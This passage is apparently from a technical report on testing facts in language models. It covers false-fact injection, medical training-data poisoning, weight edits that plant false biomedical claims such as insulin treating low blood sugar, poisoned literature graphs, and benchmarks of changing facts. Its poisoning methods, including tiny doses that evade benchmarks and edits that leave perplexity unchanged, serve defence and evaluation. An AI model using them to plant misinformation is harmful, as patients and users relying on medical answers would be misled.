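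A small difference on a task can mean that the model never learned the injected facts, or that it learned them and the task doesn't depend on them. The LAMA results help to tell which. BERT lost more than half of its LAMA score, so the altered text clearly changed what it could state, and its steady scores elsewhere suggest that those tasks hardly use such facts. ERNIE lost only about 4 points on LAMA, so its steady scores on other tasks are weaker evidence. The false embeddings may have had little influence on a model that had already learned from ordinary text. K-Adapter has no LAMA score, so there is no way to tell whether it learned any of the false facts.

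LAMA counts only true answers, so a lower score doesn't show whether a model learned the falsehoods or just failed to learn the truth. Cao and colleagues give an example of BERT completing an injected falsehood, that the singer Lorde was born in Disney, but don't report how often this happened.

Their broader conclusion, that the correctness of injected facts has very little effect on other tasks, also depends on which tasks were tested. Identifying a relation in a sentence, for example, mostly requires reading the sentence. With five runs per model, the tests could miss small losses, since BERT's score on one relation-extraction dataset varied by about a point between seeds.

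### The same exam score but different decisions

Tian and Rizoiu's MMLU result agrees with this for a current model. But they also looked at decisions that depend on the false facts, and those did change. Their test is a game called Guess the Capital:

1. They train one copy of a model on false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and a matched copy on true ones. Neither copy sees the game in training.
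2. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities.
3. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the seven answers. The questions overlap enough for the rule to correct any single wrong answer.

Because the rule never changes, a different choice of city must come from the model's answers. With 1,000 statements per country, five of the eight models gave these results. The arrows run from the copy trained on true statements to the copy trained on false ones:

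| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False capital chosen in game | Game accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Most decisions in the game stayed correct, even though the damage looked almost total in the direct test. The game's error correction explains part of this gap. The form of the questions probably matters too, because in the direct test the model completes a statement much like the ones in its training, while in the game it answers questions about groups of cities. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, although it chose the false capital only 10.3 points more often. When some answers fit the true capital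 and others fit the false one, the rule can lead to a third city, so a tester who counts only choices of the false capital will underestimate the harm.

Damaged facts could affect the game even when they passed the direct test. After training on 500 false statements per country, Qwen2.5-0.5B still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those 15 cases produced 26 of the 63 boards on which a correct choice turned into the false capital. Two copies trained on true statements differed in this way on about three boards. The true capital's average lead, measured in log-probability per token, had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15. Both leads count as a pass on a pass-or-fail test, so it is better to report the size of the lead.

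Retraining on the truth didn't always repair the damage. In one experiment, models that had learned false capitals in place of true ones preferred the true capital at least 96.4% of the time after correction, but their game accuracy was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that started from true statements scored 88.4% after the same correction. The models first trained on false capitals rarely chose them after correction. They answered almost at random, which suggests that they had lost the ability to use the facts in this form rather than retained the falsehoods. The result comes from three runs of one model. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

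Tian and Rizoiu also trained a Qwen3.5 model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police in New South Wales had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. Answers from models trained on the posts included false claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 cases, compared with 3 after training on corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other eight.

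In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. The phrase "arrests for arson" led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers, even when the passages gave the correct number, 24. No answers made this claim when the passages gave the false number, 183, with the correct wording. In graph terms, a model can learn a false relation without the false value attached to it, so the relation and the value need separate tests.

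### Medical misinformation in training data

Those experiments used concentrated doses of false text. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested how small a dose is enough to harm a model. They had a language model write articles containing harmful medical advice, mixed these into the Pile, a public collection of training text, and trained models from scratch on the result.

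In models with 1.3 billion parameters, the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text. In a model with 4 billion parameters, a share of just 0.001% significantly raised the rate of harmful output. That model trained on about 105 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles of average length. The study's supplement describes only these models, which are much smaller than GPT-4 and Llama 2, although an article by NYU Langone, the lead researcher's institution, gives the impression that the team poisoned those two.

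To measure harm, people read hundreds of passages that the models wrote from short openings, such as the name of a medical concept followed by "treatment" or "risks". *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful passages for the 0.001% dose but does not specify whether this means percentage points.

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on the seven standard benchmarks Alber and colleagues used, five of them medical. One reason the benchmarks did not detect the damage is that the medical questions are spread over all of medicine. If 1% of MedQA's 1,273 test questions concerned a poisoned topic and the model got all of them wrong, its score would fall by at most one percentage point, which is within sampling error. Models this small probably also do little better than guessing on medical exams, so their scores have little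 room to fall. The exams are also multiple-choice, while the harm appeared in free text.

Alber and colleagues tried to repair poisoned models by telling them to follow evidence-based medicine, by supplying relevant research abstracts, and by fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these reduced harmful output significantly. The models had no training in following instructions, so instructions and abstracts might help more in a chatbot with that training.

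### A knowledge graph as a filter

Since they couldn't repair the model, they checked its output against a graph of 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 triples:

1. GPT-4 extracts triples from the text that the model wrote.
2. An embedding model matches each entity and relation to the closest one in the graph.
3. If the graph contains the matched triple, the filter accepts it. If not, the filter treats it as possible misinformation. For a negative statement, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the verdict is reversed.

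The filter caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, for an F1 of 0.857. Its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the filter also flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Its F1 was only slightly better than the F1 of about 0.83 that flagging every passage would have given. If only 1% of a system's passages were harmful, and the filter flagged harmful and harmless passages at the same rates, fewer than 2% of the passages it flagged would be harmful.

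The filter rejects any triple it can't find in the graph, which amounts to a closed-world assumption. When Alber and colleagues tested it on triples taken directly from the graph and on scrambled versions, its F1 was 0.993. The matching step therefore works well, and most of the errors must come from extracting triples from prose and from true facts that the graph lacks. A filter like this could pick out passages for a person to check, but it would block too much correct advice to work unsupervised.

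### A false fact written into the weights

Someone who can change a model's weights can insert false information without poisoning its training text. In *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2023) inserted 1,038 false biomedical statements into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. One false statement was that insulin treats low blood sugar instead of high blood sugar. Each attack changed a single layer, about 1.1% of the weights.

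The method treats the layer as a lookup table. Its weights W turn a vector k, which represents a subject such as insulin, into a vector v, which represents what the model associates with it. The attacker chooses a vector v′ that makes the false statement likely and looks for new weights that produce it:

$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert Wk - v' \rVert^2$$

Han and colleagues attacked GPT-J with edits similar to those developers use to update facts. Before the attack, the model gave the false completion a higher probability than the true one for 2.4% of the statements, and afterwards for 99.7%. With three new wordings of each prompt, the figure rose from 3.9% to 95.0%, so the edit affected more than one sentence. When the model wrote longer texts from related prompts, 79.8% of its completions were closer in meaning to the false statement than to the true one. The study's main measure, abbreviated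 as ASR, compares the probabilities of only two completions and doesn't require the model to have been right at first, so it differs from the attack success rate used for question tests.

The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, was 7.82 both before and after the attack. Because perplexity is an average over all the text, one changed fact about insulin would hardly affect it, so it won't reveal the attack. Han and colleagues take the unchanged score to mean that the attack is hard to detect, but a direct question about insulin would have revealed it immediately.

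A later version of the study, *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), adds a test of Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters. After the researchers inserted false statements related to US medical exam questions, the model gave different answers to 36.0% of the questions. This figure includes any changes from wrong to right. Some of the changes may also come from the editing process rather than the false statements, because there was no control model with true statements inserted in the same way.

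Unlike poisoned training data, this kind of tampering is simple to check for. A user can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the weights file, and compare it with the developer's. If the two differ, the file has changed, but a match doesn't show that the developer's own copy is sound.

### False papers in a literature graph

A false paper can do damage even earlier, when a program builds the graph. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a graph of drugs, diseases and genes that a program had extracted from 3.8 million abstracts. Embedding models ranked the drugs by relevance to a disease. Adding a single false link between a drug and a disease raised the share of drugs that ranked in the top ten from 1.9% to 64.3%.

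An attacker can't usually edit such a graph directly, so Yang and colleagues also had a language model write a false abstract for each drug-disease pair. Adding a single abstract to the collection moved 71.3% of the pairs from the top 1,000 to the top ten. Small changes to genuine documents can also do harm. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), altering 60 of 134,072 words cut a retrieval system's accuracy from 95% to 50%.

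One abstract among millions can matter because a drug is protected by the number of its links, not by the size of the collection. A drug with few links depends heavily on each of them, and Yang and colleagues found that rare and new drugs were the most vulnerable. A false claim about warfarin, by contrast, would be set against thousands of other papers. Graphs built from peer-reviewed articles resisted the attack better than graphs of the same size built from preprints, as did larger graphs with more types of entity.

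The defences had the same weakness as the medical filter. A strict program for removing suspicious links blocked much of the attack but also removed many genuine links. Even when GPT-4 screened the abstracts strictly, 78.2% of the false ones passed.

The study measured rankings and did not test the output of a language model trained on the graph. Ordinary text might correct a false triple about a common drug, but it would offer less protection for a rare one. To look for the most exposed triples, a developer can find those supported by only one paper, remove each paper in turn and check how much the rankings change.

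### Missing facts: inference or recall

A different difficulty in testing for missing facts during development is making sure that they really are missing. In knowledge graph completion, a tester hides a triple and asks a model to rank the possible answers to a query such as (warfarin, belongs to class, ?). An embedding model has to infer the answer from the remaining triples, but a language model pretrained on ordinary text may recall it from that text.

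If a model has memorized some of the hidden triples, its score overstates how well it infers missing facts. Suppose a tester hides 100 triples, and the model has memorized 40 and infers 18 of the other 60. It scores 58%, but would score about 30% on facts that are new to it.

Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?*, tried to separate the two by changing the text attached to a graph while keeping its links. Each entity in their graphs has a name and a short description:

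| Version | Names | Descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual world | Exchanged between entities | Same text, with the new names |
| Anonymised entities | Random strings | Same text, with the new names |
| Inconsistent descriptions | Original or exchanged | Real text that no longer fits the links |
| Fully anonymised | Original or random strings | Random strings |

In other versions, they also changed the names of the relations. They trained four language-model systems on these graphs, starting from either pretrained or random weights. Random weights contain nothing learned in pretraining, so the comparison shows how much pretraining contributes.

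With the original text, pretrained weights always did better. On Wikidata5m, where Sakai and colleagues could run only one of the systems, the advantage was large only when the names and descriptions were unchanged, which points to recall. On two smaller graphs, pretraining still helped in some of the altered versions, which they attribute to a general ability to read text. They conclude that pretraining teaches some inference, although most of the improvement comes from the text attached to entities and relations.

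Knowledge from pretraining could also interfere with learning. KGT5, a system that writes out the name of its answer, learned little from a graph with altered entity names when it started from pretrained weights, but did learn from it when it started from random ones. So, as with the numbered entities in BRINK, a lower score after renaming doesn't measure lost memory alone.

The graphs had other shortcuts. In WN18RR, a graph of word meanings, about 15% of the hidden answers appeared in the description supplied with the query, so a system could copy them. Changing the relation names made little difference to the scores, perhaps because many entities occur with only one relation. A tester should remove questions like these before deciding that a model can infer missing facts. Using invented facts, or facts more recent than the model's training text, largely prevents the model from answering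 from memory and keeps the names readable.

### A checklist for developers

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes expert screening of a whole training set as impractical, and *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns against using benchmark scores as the main sign of safety. Developers can still do the following:

- *Record where each triple came from.* Keep the source document, its date and the program that extracted the triple. Have a person check the triples that could cause the most harm, starting with those that have only one source. Keep a hash of the finished weights.
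- *Hold some facts out.* Choose them before training and remove their inverses, aliases and paraphrases from the training material. Ask the original model about them first, since it may already know the answers.
- *Train matched controls.* Use the same amount of training with true facts, with false facts and with neutral text, and repeat the run on true facts with another seed. If full training runs cost too much, do this for the fine-tuning stage.
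- *Test single facts.* Ask about each important fact in several wordings, in both directions and in a task that depends on it. Record how strongly the model prefers the true answer, and count any false answer that the training material could have taught it.

Random sampling is a poor substitute for testing the important facts one by one. If five out of 1,000 facts are false, a random check of 100 will miss all five about 59% of the time.

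## Testing facts that change over time

Unlike an alias swap or a rewording, a change to a fact also changes the correct answer, so a model that repeats the old answer is wrong. A test therefore has to check that the model updates its answers about facts that have changed and keeps its other answers the same.

### Four questions from one changed fact

A dated triple adds a start date and an end date to the head, relation and tail. The warfarin graph has one, for Coumadin's seller in Canada. It ended in 2020 with no successor, so the correct answer for 2021 is that the brand has no Canadian seller. More often, a new value starts when the old one ends, which gives two dated triples.

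Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, built a test from a reform that produced thousands of such pairs. The reform took effect in Vietnam on 1 July 2025. It merged most of the country's 63 provinces, leaving 34, did away with all 696 districts, and cut the number of wards (their word for all the smallest units, rural or urban) from 10,035 to 3,321. The ward of Lạc An had been in Bình Dương province, which became part of Ho Chi Minh City:

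- (area of Lạc An, in province, Bình Dương, until 30 June 2025)
- (area of Lạc An, in province, Ho Chi Minh City, from 1 July 2025)

A tester can get four questions from this pair:

| Question about | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| The present value | Which province is the area of Lạc An in now? | Ho Chi Minh City |
| A past value | Which province was it in in 2024? | Bình Dương |
| The date of change | When did it become part of Ho Chi Minh City? | 1 July 2025 |
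| A consequence | Is it in the same province as Hòa Hiệp, from the former Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province? | Yes, because the reform merged both provinces into the city |

The first question uses the word "now", so its answer can go out of date. Phan and Nguyen's answer key takes "now" to mean 1 July 2025. During 2026, three provinces became centrally run cities, and four of the 7,995 answers are already correct only for 1 July 2025.

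### Four kinds of error

An *outdated* answer was true before the time in question but not at that time, such as "Bình Dương" when the question is about the present. An *anachronistic* answer became true only after the time in question, such as "Ho Chi Minh City" when the question is about 2024. A *plainly wrong* answer, such as "Hanoi", was never true. A model is *inconsistent across wordings* if it gives different answers to the same question worded in two ways.

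Suppose a tester has 200 changed facts and asks about the present value in two wordings and about a past value in one:

| Result | Number of facts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present value, first wording: correct | 130 | 65% |
| Present value, first wording: outdated | 50 | 25% |
| Present value, first wording: plainly wrong | 20 | 10% |
| Past value: correct | 160 | 80% |
| Past value: anachronistic | 30 | 15% |
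| Past value: plainly wrong | 10 | 5% |
| Present value: different answers to the two wordings | 40 | 20% |

The last row overlaps with the others, because at least one of two conflicting answers must be an error. The present and past scores should stay separate, because a model that always gives the old value and one that always gives the new value would both average 50%.

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *LLMs as Repositories of Factual Knowledge*, put time-sensitive questions to 24 models, some closed and some with public weights or training data. They measured whether the answers were accurate and whether they stayed consistent when the prompts changed. They also tested existing methods of improving accuracy and consistency and proposed their own, entity-aware fine-tuning (ENAF), which gives the model a structured representation of entities during fine-tuning to make its answers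 more stable across prompts. Greater stability can remove inconsistent answers without removing outdated ones, since a model may give the same outdated answer, such as "Bình Dương", under every wording.

### Questions from recent medical documents

Another way to test new knowledge is to write questions from documents that appeared after the models' training ended. *BioPulse-QA* (Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues, 2026) uses 58 drug labels, 50 clinical trial reports and 54 clinical guidelines from January 2024 to February 2025. GPT-4o drafted questions and answers, and experts reviewed them. The final 2,280 question-answer pairs include reworded and misspelt versions.

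The models tested were GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, all now older models. GPT-o1 did best on drug labels, with an F1 of 0.92. Trial reports were much harder. When the answer was a phrase to copy from the report, scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. Of the 91 incorrect results on trial reports, 83 were "Not available", an answer the models sometimes gave even when the text contained the information.

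Bhattarai and colleagues conclude that rewording affects models more than typos do. Rewording did change the scores more, but it raised seven of the 12, lowered four and left one unchanged. Gemini's score on guidelines rose from 0.65 to 0.80, which fragile knowledge doesn't easily explain. The scoring counts words shared with the reference answer, so some of the change may come from how the answers were phrased.

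The models received the source text, so the benchmark tests how well they read new documents. It doesn't show what happens when a document contradicts a model's memory. A new drug label can also repeat facts that are many years old. To use the benchmark to test changed facts, a tester would need to find the earlier version of each label and keep only the questions whose answers differ between the two versions.

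### Comparing versions of a graph

Two copies of a graph from different dates supply both the old answer and the new one. *WikiFactDiff* (2024) compares Wikidata on 4 January 2021 with Wikidata on 27 February 2023 and contains 327,000 updates, including replaced values, facts that ended and new entities. *LiveSearchBench* (2025) automates the process so that it can be repeated:

1. A program converts both copies into triples.
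2. It keeps the triples that are new or changed in the later copy.
3. It drops entities with incomplete records or ambiguous names.
4. It writes questions of varying difficulty, each with a single answer that anyone can check in Wikidata.

This method detects changes to the graph, which may come long after changes in the world. If a volunteer recorded in a graph in 2026 that Coumadin was no longer sold in Canada, the method would count a six-year-old change as new. It would also count corrections of old mistakes as changes in the world.

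Using start and end dates stored in the graph avoids this problem. *StaleBench* (2026), which tests whether an AI agent's memory returns outdated facts, uses Wikidata's dates to determine which value is current. It starts with 5,839 facts and keeps the 892 that had a single value each year and changed at least once between 2010 and 2020. Facts that never changed can't produce an outdated answer, so they serve only as distractors.

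*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) applies stricter rules to 8,746 changes of office holder, in posts such as head of state, chief executive and head coach. One person's term must end as the next person's begins, each post must have a single holder, and the earlier holder must have served long enough to have appeared in training text.

ViAdminShift uses official conversion tables instead of copies of a graph, but each row amounts to a pair of dated triples. An independent mapping agreed with the tables on 10,564 of 10,565 official pairs. ViAdminShift also includes results for models from 2026, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

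Up-to-date models lose marks when a benchmark's answer key is old, and old reference passages add to the problem. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) reports that models gave obsolete answers more often when they received the passages that come with popular older benchmarks.

### Models that know the new fact but give the old one

A model that gives an outdated answer may still have the new fact in its weights. Hossain and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to the old and new office holders, first for a plain question ("Who is the chairperson?") and then for a dated one ("As of 2022, who was the chairperson?"). They count a conflict if the plain question favours the old name and the dated question clearly favours the new one. The new name must also have an average log-probability of at least −3 per token under the dated question, equivalent to a probability of about 5% per token.

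Hossain and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, none of them trained as a chatbot. With the plain question, the models ranked the old name above the new one in 53% to 54% of all cases. A result this close to chance is expected if the models had often learned neither name. Of the changes that passed the probability threshold, 4.1% to 10.3% were conflicts. Adding a date to the prompt switched 61% to 81% of the conflicts to the new name. But they had selected these cases because the models ranked the new name higher when the question included a date, so adding a date would probably correct a smaller share of outdated answers in general.

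Phan and Nguyen found a much larger effect in chatbots' written answers. They tested 67 models on wards whose province had merged into one with a different name. Each question had three versions: a plain one, one that began with "as of" and a date one month after the reform, and one that mentioned the reform. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it got at least half of the wards right when the question mentioned it, and 20 models did.

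On the plain questions, 14 of those 20 models gave only the new province for at most 11% of wards. Among the models with no date in a built-in template, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 52%. Adding the date alone brought six models to 100%. It helped some others less. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 20% with the date, but 78% when the question mentioned the reform.

Giving a date in the question is safer than mentioning the reform, which encourages models to guess. MiniMax-M3, which didn't pass the threshold, rose from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reform, probably by naming a plausible neighbouring province. When the question gave only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models that had gained in the same way stayed between 1% and 8%.

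The wording of the questions may explain some of the outdated answers. The questions named a district that no longer exists, so a model could reasonably assume that the user meant the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about wards by their new names, without a district. For names that had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek still gave the old province 82% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so the original wording seems to explain much of the problem for these two models.

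GPT-6 failed a natural test of whether a model draws the consequences of a fact it knows. Without a date, it correctly named the province that had absorbed each of 29 old provinces. But it was among the 14 models that rarely gave the new province for a ward inside one of them, even though that answer follows from the merger. GPT-6 also named the right new ward only 40% of the time, even with the reform mentioned. A new ward's name can't be inferred from the province merger, so the errors in naming wards point to missing knowledge rather than a failure of inference.

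### Where to put the date

Many chatbots receive today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes. In Phan and Nguyen's follow-up tests on 80 wards, 10 of 12 models with reasoning switched off gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers, even with the date in the system prompt. Adding "as of" and the date to the question worked better for all eight models compared, although one model's improvement was too small to be sure of. For GPT-6, the share of answers with only the old province fell by 74 percentage points.

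Seven of eight models never gave only the old province as the answer when reasoning was switched on and the question included the date. Offering a tool that looks up the date had little effect by itself, because five of six models without reasoning never used it.

A scoring program needs to handle answers that name both provinces. When Claude Opus 5.5 used reasoning and had the date in its system prompt, 96% of its answers named both, nearly always the old one first. A program that reads only the first name would mark these as outdated, even though they tell the user about the change. Separately counting the answers that give only the old value shows how often the user gets no warning.

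### Three ways to update a system

| Method | What changes | Main attraction | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the weights | A small part of the model, for one fact at a time | The model needs no graph when it answers | The old value survives in other wordings or in consequences |
| Continue training | Many weights, through new text | One run can cover many facts | The model loses unrelated knowledge |
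| Change the supplied graph | A triple and its dates | People can inspect the change and undo it | The model answers from memory or from an old triple |

Further training can weaken a model's general abilities even when the new text is true. Tian and Rizoiu's control model lost about 4 points on a general exam after it trained on correct statements about capital cities. One compromise is to train only part of the model. *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning* (2024) tested this with about 15,000 changes from Apple's knowledge graph and found that the middle layers mattered most for questions that combine several facts. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT, two editing methods, performed poorly on such questions.

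### Four tests of an edit

Suppose a developer edits a model so that it places the area of Lạc An in Ho Chi Minh City:

| Test | Question | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | Which province is the area of Lạc An in now? | Ho Chi Minh City |
| Rewording | To which province does the area of Lạc An belong today? | Ho Chi Minh City |
| Consequence | Is it in the same province as Hòa Hiệp? | Yes |
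| Unrelated fact | Which province is Mù Cả in? | Lai Châu, as before |

The consequence depends on a second fact, so the tester first has to check that the model places Hòa Hiệp in Ho Chi Minh City. Otherwise a wrong answer may be unrelated to the edit. Inverse questions, such as which areas the city contains, also belong in this group.

Two benchmarks from 2023 introduced systematic tests of whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that depend on it. MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, tests this with multi-hop questions, and RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, checks whether an edit spreads to facts that follow from it. Phan and Nguyen point out that many edits in such benchmarks are invented, and that even the real ones are entered as separate triples, whereas a real event often changes many triples at once. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* extends this work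 by testing whether a model carries new knowledge that conflicts with its own through several steps of reasoning.

Yi, Lever and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?*, applied the other three tests to triples from SNOMED CT, a large graph of clinical terms. They call a fact rare if its two entities appear together in fewer than ten documents in PubMed, a database of medical papers. About 81% of their test triples were rare by this rule. The results for rare facts were:

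| Method | Edited fact | Rewordings | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME (changes one layer) | 98.0% | 68.4% | 83.7% |
| MEMIT (changes several layers) | 86.2% | 47.4% | 98.1% |
| MEND (converts a training step into a small edit) | 91.3% | 46.8% | 89.6% |
| IKE (puts the fact and examples in the prompt) | 83.9% | 43.7% | 97.8% |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 32.5% | 40.4% | 96.8% |

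ROME scored almost perfectly when the test repeated the exact wording of the edit, but it failed on nearly a third of rewordings and changed about one in six unrelated answers. Fine-tuning did better on rewordings than on the edited question itself, so the model probably learned little from it.

Yi and colleagues emphasise the gap between rare and common facts. When ROME is tested on rewordings, that gap is only about 4 points (68.4% for rare facts against 72.5% for the most common), much smaller than the 30-point gap between the edited wording and the rewordings. On a separate set of questions, accuracy was about 16% lower for rare facts in relative terms.

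They attribute much of the difference to relations with several correct answers, which are common among rare facts. Treatments for Evans syndrome, for instance, include corticosteroids and rituximab. Their accuracy measure compares the answer with the tail of one triple, so a model that names a different valid treatment may be scored as wrong. The correct result of an edit also depends on whether the relation allows several answers. A new seller usually replaces the old one, but a new treatment should be added to the existing ones, and a tester has to check that those remain.

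These results are weak evidence of how a model performs after thousands of edits in a row. A developer would need almost 10,000 edits to record Vietnam's reform ward by ward. If each edit left 99.99% of unrelated facts intact, and the damage accumulated independently, only about 37% of those facts would remain intact after 10,000 edits. Real damage may accumulate faster or slower, so the tester should repeat all four tests at intervals, for example after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 edits. The tester should also retest the earliest edits, because later ones can overwrite them.

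### New facts against old memory

Changing the supplied graph does not damage the model's weights, but the model may still hold the old fact. *ViAdminShift* tested this with text passages, many of which a program had written from the conversion tables. Seven small models had no knowledge of the reform. Without passages, 88% to 95% of their answers about wards with a new name and a new province were outdated. With a passage describing the new arrangement, they answered 71% to 98% of all questions correctly, so they usually relied on the new text over what they had memorized.

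The trouble came when they received old and new passages together. The figures are the share of outdated answers:

| Passages supplied | Seven small models | Five models that know the reform |
|---|---|---|
| New only | 2% to 19% | 0% to 0.8% |
| Old and new, from the same kind of source | 14% to 30% | 0% to 5% |
| Old one written by a program, new one from Wikipedia | 32% to 62% | 1% to 16% |

Labelling the passages with their dates reduced the problem by at most 4 points for the small models. The models with knowledge of the reform did much better, but most of them are also larger or come from different companies, so that knowledge may not be the reason.

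The third row covers a separate set of 220 questions, in which the old passage stated the fact in a tidy sentence and the new one was an excerpt from an encyclopedia article. The model may have used the clearer statement regardless of its date. A graph has an advantage here because its triples all have the same format and a program can compare their dates. If the system removes expired triples before the model sees them, the model doesn't have to choose. For a question about 2024, the system would keep the triple that was valid then.

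*MuLan* (2024) found that text in the prompt changes a model's answers more easily for the kinds of facts that tend to change than for fixed ones. On that evidence, a prompt should more easily change a model's answer about who sells Coumadin than its answer about warfarin's drug class. A test that includes only office holders and company owners could therefore overestimate how easily a prompt can correct a model's answers about facts it treats as permanent.

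### Why stability is the wrong goal

Most facts don't change in any given year, so a score over all facts can reward a model that never updates. Suppose that 100 facts out of 1,000 have changed:

| System | Changed facts right | Unchanged facts right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never updates | 0 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 90.0% |
| Updates most facts, with little damage | 90 of 100 | 855 of 900 | 94.5% |
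| Updates every fact, with more damage | 100 of 100 | 790 of 900 | 89.0% |

The system that never updates scores higher overall than the third system, even though it gets every changed fact wrong. It would do even better on a consistency score, because its answers never change. Changed and unchanged facts need separate scores, and the rule for expected answers has to specify which facts should change.

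Phan and Nguyen could do this because the reform left some wards untouched. The small models got 73% to 91% of questions about those wards right, but only 0% to 1% when both the ward and its province had changed. The high scores don't show much knowledge of geography, because the questions named the unit and a model could answer by repeating it.

Some stronger models made the opposite mistake and changed facts that should have stayed the same. When the question included a date, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 moved some wards from provinces that had kept their names into neighbouring ones, which lowered their accuracy on such wards by about 20 points. When the question mentioned the reform, Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy on untouched wards fell from 99% to 33% on two of the question types. The best control facts are ones that the same event could have changed but didn't, because unrelated questions about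 chemistry or films would probably not have revealed these errors.
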